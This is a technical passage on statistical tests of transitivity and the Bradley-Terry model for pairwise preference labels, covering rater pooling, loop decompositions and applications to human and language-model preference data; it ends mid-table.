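The test can also help distinguish changeable preferences from circular ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to people with injuries to part of the frontal lobe, using five items and 15 choices per pair.

### The dispute over independence

Birnbaum agrees that a WST violation does not show that anyone held a circular preference, but he thinks the triangle inequality has the same weakness. Suppose a person answers the three questions about A, B and C once in each of 100 blocks. In 66 blocks the answers form the loop A over B, B over C, C over A, and in the other 34 they form the reverse. Every block is intransitive, yet the three shares around the loop are each 0.66. They add up to less than 2, so the data pass the mixture test. Birnbaum therefore recommends analysing the combination of answers in each block instead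 of the share for each pair.

Birnbaum also disputes the assumption that makes the choice shares sufficient. Regenwetter and colleagues treat a person's choices as independent draws with fixed probabilities, and they put other questions between the repetitions to make this plausible. Birnbaum measured how often each participant's answers in their data agreed between each pair of the 20 repetitions. For 15 of the 18 participants, agreement fell as the repetitions got further apart. If the choices were independent and their probabilities fixed, the probability of at least 15 participants showing a decline would be about 0.004.

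Birnbaum and Bahra found larger changes in an experiment. A few people's answers fitted one ranking perfectly for at least two blocks of 20 choices, and later fitted the opposite ranking perfectly for at least two blocks. Independent draws from a mixture would almost never produce this pattern.

When an analyst pools people, lasting differences between them also make the pooled answers dependent. On one pair of gambles, 71 of Birnbaum's 327 participants gave different answers the two times they saw it. If the two answers were independent, about 146 would have done so. For all ten pairs, the repeated choices violated independence but fitted Birnbaum's true-and-error model, in which each person has fixed preferences within a block and makes independent errors.

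The case for using shares is mainly practical, because 20 repetitions are too few to estimate how often each of the 1,024 possible combinations of choices among five items occurs. Regenwetter and colleagues had concluded that analysing combinations would require larger experiments than anyone had run. Birnbaum's method also relies on an assumption, that preferences stay fixed within a block, and he acknowledges that they might change partway through.

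The evidence against independence seems strong, but it doesn't necessarily undermine the finding of few violations. If people tend to repeat recent answers, the shares vary more than the test assumes, which would usually produce too many rejections. Dependence between different pairs can instead produce too few. If every block follows one of the three Condorcet rankings, the shares around the loop always add up to 2, and the test never rejects. More generally, if each rater labels every pair once without forming a loop, the pooled shares must fit a mixture of rankings. In such data, looking for loops in each rater's own labels is more informative than testing the shares.

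### Deciding whether to pool raters

If every rater's comparison probabilities have the same ordering, pooling preserves WST, because an average of margins with the same sign keeps that sign. It also preserves SST if the mix of raters is the same on every pair. Even then, pooling can violate MST. For example, one group might have p12 = 0.9, p23 = 0.6 and p13 = 0.6, and another p12 = 0.6, p23 = 0.9 and p13 = 0.6. Both groups satisfy MST, but pooling them equally gives 0.75, 0.75 and 0.6, which violates it.

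If raters have different orderings, the way they are assigned to pairs can affect whether the pooled data fit a single ordering. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses 1-2-3, from best to worst, and the rest rank them 3-2-1. With random assignment, the lower-numbered response in each pair is preferred with probability 0.6, so the ordering 1-2-3 fits. But if the first group compares 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, while the second compares 1 with 3, the labels form a loop in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Analysts should therefore assign raters to pairs at random, or at least check that the mix of raters is similar across pairs.

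Testing raters separately is the only way to learn whether individual raters have orderings, but it requires each rater to label every pair many times, and few labelling projects collect that many labels from one person. It is more practical to divide raters into groups in advance, for example by language or employer, and test whether the groups have the same comparison probabilities.

Rastogi and colleagues' two-sample test does this without assuming a model of preference. Suppose each group gives k labels on a pair, and i wins X of them in the first group and Y in the second. The test computes

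X(X − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + Y(Y − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2XY/k²

On average, this equals the squared difference between the two groups' probabilities. For example, if i wins eight of ten labels in one group and three of ten in the other, the raw squared gap is 0.25. The formula gives 0.21 because it subtracts the part expected from noise. The test sums these values over all pairs, weighting them by the number of labels when the numbers differ.

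To test the total, the analyst shuffles each pair's labels between the two groups many times, recalculating the total each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a total at least as large as the real one. Small differences add up over pairs, so fewer labels are needed per pair as items are added. The number needed per pair is roughly proportional to 1/(mε²), where m is the number of items and ε is the typical difference in probability.

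Each group must give at least two labels per pair. With only one, the formula divides by zero, and Rastogi and colleagues prove that no other model-free test would work either, because a single label could come from a noisy choice or a fixed answer.

Their shuffling assumes independent labels. Comparisons taken from one person's ranking of several items are not independent, so for such data they shuffle whole rankings between groups instead. They applied this version to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and found significant differences between men and women, between people above and below 30, and between regions of Japan. The same reasoning suggests moving all of a rater's labels together when each rater contributes many.

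A significant difference doesn't mean that the groups have different orderings, because one group might have the same preferences but be more careless, which makes its margins smaller. After a significant result, the analyst should test each group for an ordering and compare the orderings. A non-significant result doesn't show that the groups agree either. The test showed no significant difference between two seasons of European football (p = 0.971), but each pair of teams had met at most twice in a season.

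### What binary labels leave unidentified

Comparison probabilities, even if known exactly, do not determine what types of rater a population contains. If half the raters rank three items 1-2-3 and half rank them 3-2-1, every comparison probability is 1/2. The same is true if half rank them 2-1-3 and half 3-1-2, or if all six rankings are equally common. Five items have 120 possible rankings, so a mixture has 119 free proportions but only ten comparison probabilities to determine them.

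Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences can't identify the distribution of rater types, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. This applies when nothing links one label to another. If the records show which rater gave each label, and raters label several pairs among the same items, each rater's combination of labels provides further information. For example, a rater who labels all three pairs among three items without forming a loop has in effect ranked them.

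Repeated labels from the same rater also help distinguish disagreement between raters from error. A comparison probability of 0.7 could mean that every rater prefers i but labels the pair incorrectly 30 per cent of the time, or that 70 per cent of raters prefer i and nobody makes errors. Two labels from one rater on the same pair disagree 42 per cent of the time in the first case and never in the second. Two labels from different raters disagree 42 per cent of the time in both cases.

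### What a certificate refers to

Certifying WST establishes a majority ordering but does not show that any individual rater has a utility. Suppose three raters compare four items, and each prefers the lower-numbered item in every pair but one. The first rater prefers 3 to 1, the second prefers 4 to 2, and the third prefers 4 to 1. Each rater's preferences contain a loop, such as 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 for the first. But if each label comes from a rater drawn at random, the lower-numbered item in every pair wins with probability at least two thirds, so with enough labels a test would certify the ordering 1, 2, 3, 4. Relatedly, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose by a random procedure can produce few cycles without having transitive preferences.

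The ordering also belongs to a particular population of raters and may change if the mix of raters changes. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues that fitting a Bradley-Terry model treats labels as noisy readings of one shared truth, although raters may legitimately disagree because they have different values. A majority ordering can exist whether the disagreement comes from noise or from values. Micha also reports that when the reward is a linear function of a response's features, fitting Bradley-Terry can fail to recover a majority ordering even if some linear reward would match it. So the trained reward model may not follow a certified ordering.

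The labelling procedure also matters. Rastogi and colleagues analysed six online tasks, such as judging ages from photographs and distances between cities, in which workers were randomly assigned either to compare items or to rate them. Comparisons derived from the ratings differed significantly from the direct comparisons (p = 0.003), so a certificate based on direct comparisons may not hold for preferences inferred from ratings. The certificate also covers only the items that raters compared, so adding one new response to a prompt can create a loop.

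Preference data can fit a utility ordering even when the preferred answers are wrong. For example, if most raters share the same misconception about which cities are far apart, their labels can perfectly fit an ordering that ranks the distances incorrectly.

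## Testing the Bradley-Terry model itself

Rejecting weak or strong stochastic transitivity (WST or SST) also rejects the Bradley-Terry model, because the model implies both. Data that pass those tests give the model little support, since many other models also imply WST and SST. With p12 = 0.7 and p23 = 0.8, SST allows p13 to be anything from 0.8 to 1, whereas Bradley-Terry allows only 0.903. With ten items, nine score differences determine all 45 comparison probabilities under Bradley-Terry, while SST only restricts which probabilities can be larger than others.

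A direct test takes Bradley-Terry as its null hypothesis and allows any comparison probabilities as the alternative, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how the model might fail. The classical version is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit of the best Bradley-Terry scores with that of the observed shares. Because Bradley-Terry imposes equations rather than inequalities like those of WST, the test statistic follows an ordinary chi-square distribution if every pair has many labels. Ten items give 45 pairs and 9 free scores, so the distribution has 45 − 9 = 36 degrees of freedom.

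### Log-odds around a loop

Let ℓ_ij be the log-odds of p_ij, so that ℓ_ji = −ℓ_ij. Under Bradley-Terry, ℓ_ij = u_i − u_j, and the scores cancel around any loop:

ℓ12 + ℓ23 + ℓ31 = (u1 − u2) + (u2 − u3) + (u3 − u1) = 0

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that the converse also holds for any connected comparison graph, so Bradley-Terry holds exactly when the log-odds around every loop sum to zero. Working outwards from one item, as on a graph without loops, gives scores that fit every line used on the way. Each remaining line closes a loop. If the log-odds around that loop sum to zero, the line's log-odds must equal the difference between the scores already set.

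In the running example, the loop sum is zero only if p13 is about 0.903. Suppose instead that raters give 100 labels on each pair and the shares are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The loop sum is 0.847 + 1.386 − 1.386 = 0.847. A log-odds estimated from k labels has a variance of about 1/(kp(1 − p)), so the standard error of the sum is

√[(1/0.21 + 1/0.16 + 1/0.16)/100] ≈ 0.415

The sum is about two standard errors from zero (p = 0.04), so the test rejects Bradley-Terry at the 5 per cent level, although the shares satisfy SST.

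If raters have compared every pair, it is enough to check the sum of the log-odds around each triangle. The sum around items 1, 2, 3 and 4 equals the sum around 1, 2 and 3 plus the sum around 1, 3 and 4, because ℓ31 and ℓ13 cancel. Ten items have 120 triangles, but the 36 that contain item 1 determine all the other sums, which matches the 36 degrees of freedom. If four items are compared only in a ring, the only sum to check is the one around the ring. When each item beats the next with probability 0.7, that sum is 4 × 0.847 = 3.389, while the Bradley-Terry model requires 0.

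### The score part and the loop part

An analyst can measure how much of a set of log-odds scores can explain. The method, called HodgeRank, finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds in squared distance. The differences form the score part, and what remains is the loop part. Okahara and colleagues and Xing both trace this decomposition to work by Jiang and colleagues in 2011. For shares of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 with equal weight on each pair, it gives:

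| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Loop part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.847 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| 2 over 3 | 1.386 | 1.104 | 0.282 |
| 3 over 1 | −1.386 | −1.669 | 0.282 |

The score part sums to zero around the loop, and the loop part is the sum of 0.847 divided equally among the three pairs. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the original log-odds. The loop part accounts for about 5 per cent of that squared size.

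The majorities can fit an ordering even when the data have a loop part, as they fit the ordering 1, 2, 3 in the table. However, a large loop part can make the fitted scores disagree with the majorities. In an example of Xing's, raters prefer A to B and A to C with log-odds of 0.4 each, and B to C with log-odds of 2. A beats both other items, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives B the highest score because B beats C by a large margin.

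When pairs are missing, the loop part divides into two components, as Okahara and colleagues explain. One consists of loops around triangles, and the other, called harmonic, consists of loops that no combination of triangles can account for. In the ring of four, the whole loop part is harmonic. The harmonic component is always zero when raters have compared every pair.

Sampling error produces a loop part even if Bradley-Terry is exactly true, because the errors in different pairs' shares are independent and generally don't cancel around a loop. With true probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903 and 100 labels per pair, the loop sum has a standard error of about 0.47. As the number of items grows, a larger share of the squared error goes into the loop part. For ten items with equally large errors on all 45 pairs, that share is on average 36/45, or 80 per cent. The analyst therefore has to compare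 the observed loop part with what noise alone would produce, for example by simulating labels from the fitted Bradley-Terry model many times.

### A random walk between items

The chi-square approximation is unreliable when there are many items and only a few labels per pair. Makur and Singh developed a test for this case that uses a random walk between the items. At each step, the walk picks each opponent j of the current item i with the same small probability. If it picks j, it moves there with probability p_ji, the chance that raters prefer j to i. Otherwise it stays at i. Let π_i be the long-run share of time the walk spends at item i, which is higher for items that raters prefer.

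Under Bradley-Terry, π_i is proportional to e^(u_i), and the walk is reversible, meaning the walker moves from i to j as often as from j to i. Conversely, if π_i p_ji = π_j p_ij for every pair, and p_ij + p_ji = 1, then p_ij = π_i/(π_i + π_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows the flow from one item to another, which is the share of time spent at the first item multiplied by the probability of accepting the move.

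| | p13 = 0.903 | p13 = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of time at 1, 2 and 3 | 0.651, 0.279, 0.070 | 0.593, 0.296, 0.111 |
| Flow from 2 to 1, and back | 0.195, 0.195 | 0.207, 0.178 |
| Flow from 3 to 2, and back | 0.056, 0.056 | 0.089, 0.059 |
| Flow from 1 to 3, and back | 0.063, 0.063 | 0.119, 0.089 |

With p13 = 0.8, the flows from 3 to 2, from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 3 each exceed the reverse flow by 0.030, so the walker circulates in that direction.

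The test adds up the squared net flows over all pairs. The analyst first estimates the shares of time from the labels. If i wins X of the k labels on a pair, that pair contributes

(π_i + π_j)² X(X − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + π_i² − 2π_i(π_i + π_j)X/k

If the shares of time were known exactly, this expression would average ((π_i + π_j)p_ij − π_i)², the squared net flow. The first term contains X(X − 1)/(k(k − 1)), the proportion of pairs of labels in which both favour i, and this proportion averages p_ij². One label is enough to estimate p_ij, but estimating p_ij² requires at least two, so the test leaves out any pair of items with only one label.

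Makur and Singh treat "i against j" and "j against i" as separate comparisons, as with home and away games, so their statistic also grows if the two orders give different results. For preference labels, position bias alone can therefore lead to rejection of the model, unless the display order is random and the analyst combines the two orders.

The theory gives the threshold for rejection only up to an unknown constant, so Makur and Singh suggest two ways to set it from data. The first is to simulate many Bradley-Terry models with random scores, using the real number of labels on each pair, and take the 95th percentile of the statistic. The second is to shuffle the real labels without changing their probability under Bradley-Terry. A random walk through the labels finds a loop, such as 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, and the procedure reverses it. Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions are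 equally likely by Kolmogorov's criterion. Reversing a loop also leaves each item's number of wins unchanged, and these totals contain all the information the labels give about the scores.

After many reversals, the analyst recalculates the statistic, then repeats the process to obtain the statistic's distribution. In simulations with 10 to 100 items and 12 to 36 labels per pair, the two thresholds were close. The shuffled threshold also stayed about the same when the data violated the model. In those data, the better item in every pair won 72 per cent of the time, which satisfies SST, but Bradley-Terry would require a higher win rate between the best and worst items than between neighbours in the ranking. Makur and Singh leave the theory of the shuffling procedure to future work.

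Their guarantees also require a connected comparison graph in which all items have roughly the same number of opponents. The graph must have no bottleneck, such as two large groups of items with only a few comparisons between them. The comparison probabilities must stay away from 0 and 1, and no item's share of time may be vastly larger than another's. Complete graphs meet the conditions on the graph, and random graphs meet them with high probability if the average number of opponents is a large enough multiple of ln n, where n is the number of items. Such a random graph needs on the order of kn ln n labels, while a complete graph needs on the order of kn².

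The main theorem also requires the item with the most opponents to have at least (ln n)⁴ of them. With 100 items, that would be about 450 opponents, but an item can have at most 99. A version that requires only ln n opponents has a slightly weaker guarantee. These results are for comparisons among very large numbers of items, which is another reason to set the threshold by simulation or shuffling.

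### How small a misfit is detectable

No procedure can always decide correctly whether Bradley-Terry holds exactly, so Makur and Singh limit their alternative hypothesis to probabilities at least ε away from every Bradley-Terry model. On a complete graph, this distance is roughly the root-mean-square gap, over pairs, between the true probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley-Terry model. The detection threshold is the smallest ε at which some test can keep the sum of its two worst-case error rates at or below one half.

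With k labels on every pair of n items, the threshold is of order 1/√(nk). A rough calculation shows why. The squared gaps over about n² pairs add up to n²ε². Each pair adds noise of order 1/k to the estimate of this sum, and because the noise is independent across pairs, it totals about n/k. The signal exceeds the noise when ε² is larger than about 1/(nk). A single pair's probability is uncertain by about 1/√k, but many gaps that are too small to detect individually can be detectable together.

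Makur and Singh also prove that, on a complete graph, no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their hardest case, a hidden pairing matches each item in one half of the set with an item in the other half. Matched pairs have a win probability slightly different from 1/2, and all other pairs have a probability of exactly 1/2, so each item departs from the model against only one opponent, and the analyst doesn't know which one.

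For a fixed total number of labels, a test can detect a smaller average misfit with fewer items and more labels per pair. For example, 9,900 labels could provide two labels for each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 items, or 220 for each of the 45 pairs among ten. The detection threshold is an unknown constant times 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k is the number of labels per pair. This factor is 0.071 for 100 items and 0.021 for ten, but testing only ten items gives no information about the other 90.

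Makur and Singh applied their test to cricket and American football. The cricket data were one-day international matches from 1999 to 2017 between the eight teams that had played one another most often. They left out ties and matches on neutral grounds, and tested the most recent year, the most recent two years, and so on. The statistic exceeded the threshold for most of these periods. They attribute this partly to home advantage, so the result is weak evidence against a ranking of the teams. The football data were National Football League games from 2001 to 2016 between 15 teams. Bradley-Terry fitted much better over short periods, but the statistic exceeded the threshold over long ones. We would expect this if the model is roughly right within a season and teams' strengths change over the years.

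### Other curves and sparser graphs

In 2025, Makur and Singh extended the approach to any generalised Thurstone model with a chosen function F, in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*. The analyst splits the labels on each pair into two halves and uses the first half to fit the scores. If i wins X of the k labels in the second half, the pair contributes

X(X − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + F² − 2FX/k

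where F stands for the fitted probability that raters prefer i. The average of this is the squared gap between p_ij and the fitted probability. Splitting the labels keeps the errors in the scores independent of the labels that test them, and means that a pair needs at least three labels. In simulations with the logistic curve, the test performed about as well as the random-walk test. A version without splitting made fewer errors in total, although the theory doesn't cover it.

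The method also works if the comparison graph is disconnected. Scores can't then be compared between the separate groups of items, but the test can still detect a misfit from the labels within each group. An analyst can repeat the test as labels arrive because the error bounds hold simultaneously at all times.

For sparser graphs, the best known upper and lower bounds on the detection threshold no longer match:

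| Comparison graph | Detection is possible at | No test can go below |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(nk) |
| Every item has the same fixed number of opponents | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(n²k) |
| Single ring | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(n²k) |
| Square grid with opposite edges joined | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(n^(7/4)k) |

All entries omit constant factors. The distance in this table is divided by n even when few pairs are compared, so the same ε means a larger gap per compared pair on a sparse graph than on a complete one.

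The lower bounds build on a method that Seshadri and Ugander published in 2019. They studied the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the relative chances of choosing i or j don't depend on what else is available. Applied to pairs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. They divide the comparison graph into loops that share no lines, then construct a departure from the model by slightly raising the probabilities in one direction around each loop. The departure is hard to detect when there are many short loops and the analyst doesn't know the direction of any of them, whereas a single long loop has only one unknown direction. For complete graphs, their bound has the same order as Makur and Singh's, but they did not provide a test that reaches it. For a single ring, their method had given a bound of order 1/√(n³k), and Makur and Singh's new bound is higher.

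A ring also shows that the general test is not always the best choice. On a ring, Bradley-Terry requires only that the log-odds sum to zero. The standard error of that sum grows as √(n/k), while a consistent gap on each of the n pairs adds up in proportion to n. With enough labels to estimate the log-odds accurately, testing the sum directly should therefore detect departures of order 1/√(n²k), which matches the lower bound.

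Makur and Singh applied the 2025 test to votes from the LMSYS leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two language models' answers to the same prompt. The items are whole models, each represented by many different answers. They tested the 5 models that appeared most often, then the top 7, 9 and so on up to 21. They used at most 200 votes per pair and left out pairs with fewer than 30. For each group, they split the votes at random many times. The test statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10 per cent of the splits with few models and about 60 per cent with 21 models. The logistic and normal curves gave similar results.

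Their conclusion that groups of about nine models suit a single set of scores seems too strong. The test becomes more sensitive as items are added, so a misfit of the same size in every group would produce more rejections among 21 models than among nine. The 60 per cent is also not a p-value, because all the splits reuse the same votes.

A further experiment used games between the 12 National Basketball Association teams that had played the most games from 2002 to the 2022 season. As in the football data, both curves fitted over shorter periods but did not fit over longer ones.

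### Finding which assumption failed

Rejecting the Bradley-Terry model doesn't show whether the data are inconsistent with any utility ordering or only with the model's formula. The model's conditions are nested, so an analyst can test them separately and find the weakest one that the data violate.

| Weakest condition that fails | What the failure means | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| WST | No scores agree with every majority | Cyclic preferences; raters with different orderings |
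| SST, while WST holds | An ordering exists, but the probabilities don't depend only on score differences | Some pairs are harder to compare than others |
| Logistic formula, while SST holds | An ordering exists, but the logistic curve doesn't fit | Careless labels; another curve; no single curve |

Careless labels appear in the last row because a constant flip rate preserves SST but not the logistic formula. To investigate such a failure, the analyst can repeat the 2025 test with a normal curve or with a logistic curve adjusted for flips.

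Likelihood-ratio statistics can divide the misfit between weak stochastic transitivity (WST), strong stochastic transitivity (SST) and the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose raters give 200 labels on each of three pairs, and the shares are 0.7 for item 1 over 2, 0.8 for 2 over 3, and 0.75 for 1 over 3. These shares fit the ordering 1, 2, 3, so the statistic for WST is 0. SST requires the last share to be at least 0.8. The closest fit under SST changes both 0.8 and 0.75 to 0.775, which gives a statistic of 1.4. The best Bradley-Terry fit has probabilities of about 0.629, 0.729 and 0.821 for the three pairs, and its statistic is 16.0, including the 1.4 from SST.

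| Condition added | Increase in the statistic |
|---|---|
| WST | 0 |
| SST | 1.4 |
| Logistic formula | 14.6 |
| Total | 16.0 |

A total of 16.0 with one degree of freedom is very strong evidence against Bradley-Terry, but the 1.4 for SST could easily arise by chance. Most of the misfit therefore comes from the logistic curve, which requires item 1 to beat item 3 more often than it does.

An analyst who runs all three tests at the 5 per cent level has up to three chances of a false rejection. Starting with Bradley-Terry, and continuing to SST and then WST only after a rejection, keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at 5 per cent. If SST is true, for example, the analyst can falsely reject WST only after falsely rejecting SST.

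Even then, failing to reject SST or WST supports only a provisional conclusion about that condition. For WST, the analyst can add Toyoda's test. If that test certifies WST and Bradley-Terry is rejected, there is evidence that an ordering exists and that the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong.

Okahara and colleagues also provide a way to look for the cause of the loops. Their model divides the log-odds into a score part, a loop part, and a part that depends on known features of each pair. If those features explain most of the loops, the analyst learns what the scores leave out. An item's own features can't explain loops when they enter only as a difference between two items, because those differences always sum to zero around a loop.

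### Large samples and small misfits

With enough labels, a test will reject almost any model. When the model is true, the likelihood-ratio statistic averages roughly its degrees of freedom. Misfit adds an amount proportional to the number of labels, so even a tiny misfit eventually becomes significant.

Xing, for example, tested the Bradley-Terry model on Chatbot Arena votes, starting with 57,477 comparisons between 64 language models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31 per cent of the total, and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. This left a connected graph of 32 models and 74 pairs, with 15,001 votes. The model has 31 free score differences, so the test has 74 − 31 = 43 degrees of freedom.

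The loop part made up 4.2 per cent of the squared log-odds. In 2,000 simulations from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, where the loop part comes from noise alone, it averaged 2.5 per cent and exceeded 3.5 per cent in one simulation in twenty. The p-value was 0.008, and a likelihood-ratio statistic of 70.6 gave almost the same value. No single triangle stood out after allowing for the number of triangles, so the evidence against the model comes from the triangles taken together. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06.

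The misfit is small in practical terms. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote compared with the observed shares, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits of this remain after allowing for noise. For probabilities near 1/2, an error of e in the log-odds loses about e²/8 nats, so a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about 0.086, or roughly two percentage points in a comparison probability.

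With a tenth as many votes, the same misfit would raise the statistic by only about 2.8 above its expected value of 43, and the test would rarely reject. With ten times as many, it would raise the statistic by about 276, which would be overwhelming evidence against the model. The scores would predict votes equally well in both cases, so an analyst should report the size of the misfit along with the p-value.

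An analyst may be able to use the detection threshold to show that a misfit is small. If a test rejects at least 95 per cent of the time whenever the distance from Bradley-Terry is ε or more, the analyst can conclude from a non-rejection, with a 5 per cent error rate, that the distance is less than ε. The constants in Makur and Singh's bounds are unknown, so the analyst can't calculate ε from them. Simulations can estimate ε for particular kinds of departure from the model, but they can't cover every kind.

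Whether a misfit is harmless depends on how the scores are used. Makur and Singh compare ranking items by the share of time the random walk spends at each with ranking them by Borda count, an item's total probability of beating the others. Under Bradley-Terry, the two rankings agree on a complete graph. They construct probabilities at a distance of order 1/√n from the model where the two rankings order a pair of items differently. With a fixed number of labels per pair, the detection threshold is of the same order, so a barely detectable misfit can change a ranking. In their example, however, the two items are almost equal by Borda count, differing by only 0.01.

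## What the tests have found in human and language-model preferences

Researchers have applied these tests to people's choices, to the choices language models make when asked for a preference, and to language models' judgments of other models' answers. The evidence is thinnest for human labels on language-model answers, the usual training data for reward models.

### People's choices

In the gamble experiments by Tversky and by Regenwetter and colleagues, each participant made 20 choices on each of ten pairs. Rastogi and colleagues compared groups of people using 5,000 respondents' rankings of ten kinds of sushi. These rankings give far more labels per pair, but only one from each respondent. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) used the rankings to calculate the share of people who preferred each kind to each other kind, then checked all 120 triples.

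All 120 triples satisfied weak stochastic transitivity (WST), and 92 (76.67 per cent) satisfied strong stochastic transitivity (SST). Chen and colleagues also examined 249 women of similar age and regional background, expecting fewer conflicts among similar raters. All the triples satisfied WST, but only 83 (69.17 per cent) satisfied SST.

These are observed shares, without a formal test. A share based on 249 labels has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so sampling error may explain some of the 37 failures of SST. Sampling error is less likely to explain the 28 failures among all 5,000 respondents, where the standard error is about 0.7 points.

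The WST result is more striking because none of the 120 triples formed a majority loop. If people ranked the ten kinds at random, about 9 per cent of triples, or roughly ten, would form one. A majority ordering of these ten kinds therefore probably exists. To confirm it, an analyst would need to know the margins and resample whole rankings instead of single labels. An analyst can't use these data to test for a mixture of orderings, because complete rankings always fit such a mixture.

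### Human labels on language-model answers

No one appears to have published a formal test of WST or SST on repeated human labels of individual language-model answers. In the closest work, Makur and Singh, and separately Xing, tested the Bradley-Terry model on Chatbot Arena votes. Those tests compare whole language models, so even a perfect fit would not show that people's preferences among several answers to one prompt follow an ordering.

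Researchers have more often assumed transitivity than tested it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) adopts strong stochastic transitivity (SST) as a modelling principle and considers only models in which the probability that one chatbot beats another depends on the difference in their scores. Chen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that raters of language-model answers have the same comparison probabilities, but their experiments use sushi rankings and music listening.

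Large data sets don't necessarily help. Jahan and colleagues' LFQA-HP-1M has 1.3 million human preferences between long answers. The preferences in its largest source come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. One comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. Because each comment has a single score, these labels can never form a loop, whatever the voters' preferences. The answers are also forum comments, not language-model responses.

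### Repeated choices by seven language models

Repeated labels are much easier to collect from a language model than from people, because a program can ask the same question many times and the answers vary. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used repeated labels from seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

In four tasks of 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, the more populous of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. With M answers under each condition, every pair has up to 8M labels, but the paper does not give M.

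The test measures the SST deficit, which is how far the shares fall short of SST. It ranks the items by average win rate, an item's mean share against all the others. For each triple, it takes the larger of two shares, the top item's against the middle one and the middle item's against the bottom one, and subtracts the top item's share against the bottom one. Negative results count as zero. If the three shares are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, for example, the triple's deficit is 0.05. The SST deficit is the average over all 19,600 triples.

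Sampling error produces some deficit even if SST holds, so Chawla and colleagues simulate how much to expect. They fit a curve that predicts each pair's share from the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls and equals 1/2 when the gap is zero, so its predictions always satisfy SST. They then draw 1,000 sets of labels from these predictions, each with as many labels per pair as the real data. The p-value is the proportion of simulated sets with a deficit at least as large as the real one.

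With all prompts and orders pooled, the test rejected the null hypothesis in nearly every combination of model and task. Chawla and colleagues then repeated it separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The reported results cover 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the test rejected in all eight conditions for each of them. (The text gives p < 0.01 for these tests, while the table of results gives p ≤ 0.05.)

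The violations vary widely in size. The median excess over the simulated deficit was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, or about nine percentage points per triple. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was 0.0002, which is statistically significant but negligible.

### Whether one ordering could still fit

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain these choices under any independent, identically distributed noise. This conclusion concerns SST, which such noise implies, and does not rule out a utility ordering. Suppose a model prefers item 1 to 2 with probability 0.9, 2 to 3 with probability 0.8, and 1 to 3 with probability 0.8. The last probability is 0.1 below the 0.9 that SST requires, a deficit larger than any median excess in the study, yet the ordering 1, 2, 3 matches the majority preference in every pair.

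The reported results include one example that looks like a violation of WST. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But this is one triple, chosen from 19,600 as an illustration and not tested separately. The reported statistics don't show whether such loops are more common than sampling error would produce. The likelihood-ratio test for WST, or Toyoda's test for certifying it, would address that question.

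The simulated null hypothesis is also narrower than it should be. In a Bradley-Terry model of 50 items with scores spaced 0.2 apart, the top item beats the fourth with probability 0.65, and the 24th beats the 26th with probability 0.60. But average win rates differ by only 0.037 in the first pair and by 0.040 in the second. The null hypothesis excludes this model because its curve for win probability never falls as the gap in average win rates widens, so it can't give the first pair the higher probability. Chawla and colleagues justify the curve with an approximation for scores that lie close together. When scores are spread out, the false rejection rate may differ from the stated one. This matters less with many labels, since the deficit then approaches zero whenever SST holds, but the reader can't judge how much less without knowing M.

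The control for presentation order has a more serious problem. Within each condition, the item with the lower number always comes first, or always second, so the control does not reduce any bias towards one position. Suppose a model would choose A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with 0.8 and A over C with 0.9, but one time in five picks the first item shown. If the display order is C, A, B, these probabilities become 0.76, 0.64 and 0.72. SST now fails by 0.04 entirely because of the display order, and balancing the two orders would restore it.

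The pooled test balances presentation order, so a constant position bias can't explain its rejections. But it mixes four prompts, which might produce different orderings, just as different raters do. A test that fixed the prompt and balanced presentation order would avoid both problems.

The letters used to label the options are another possible cause. The prompts give the two items random letters so that a preference for particular letters does not favour particular items. But the published algorithm draws the letters once for each pair and keeps them for every prompt and order. If a model prefers "A" to "Q", that preference would distort every judgment of a pair with those letters, and collecting more judgments would not average it out.

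Even so, SST probably fails for most of these models, given the pooled rejections and the size of many violations. The evidence against WST is much weaker.

### One ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several orderings, perhaps because it learned from many people with different values. To investigate this, they fit a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, in which each label comes from either a randomly chosen set of scores or a fair coin flip. They measure the effective number of orderings, which is k when k orderings have equal weight and lower when some have more weight than others.

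Each cell in the table gives the median SST excess, followed by the effective number of orderings.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
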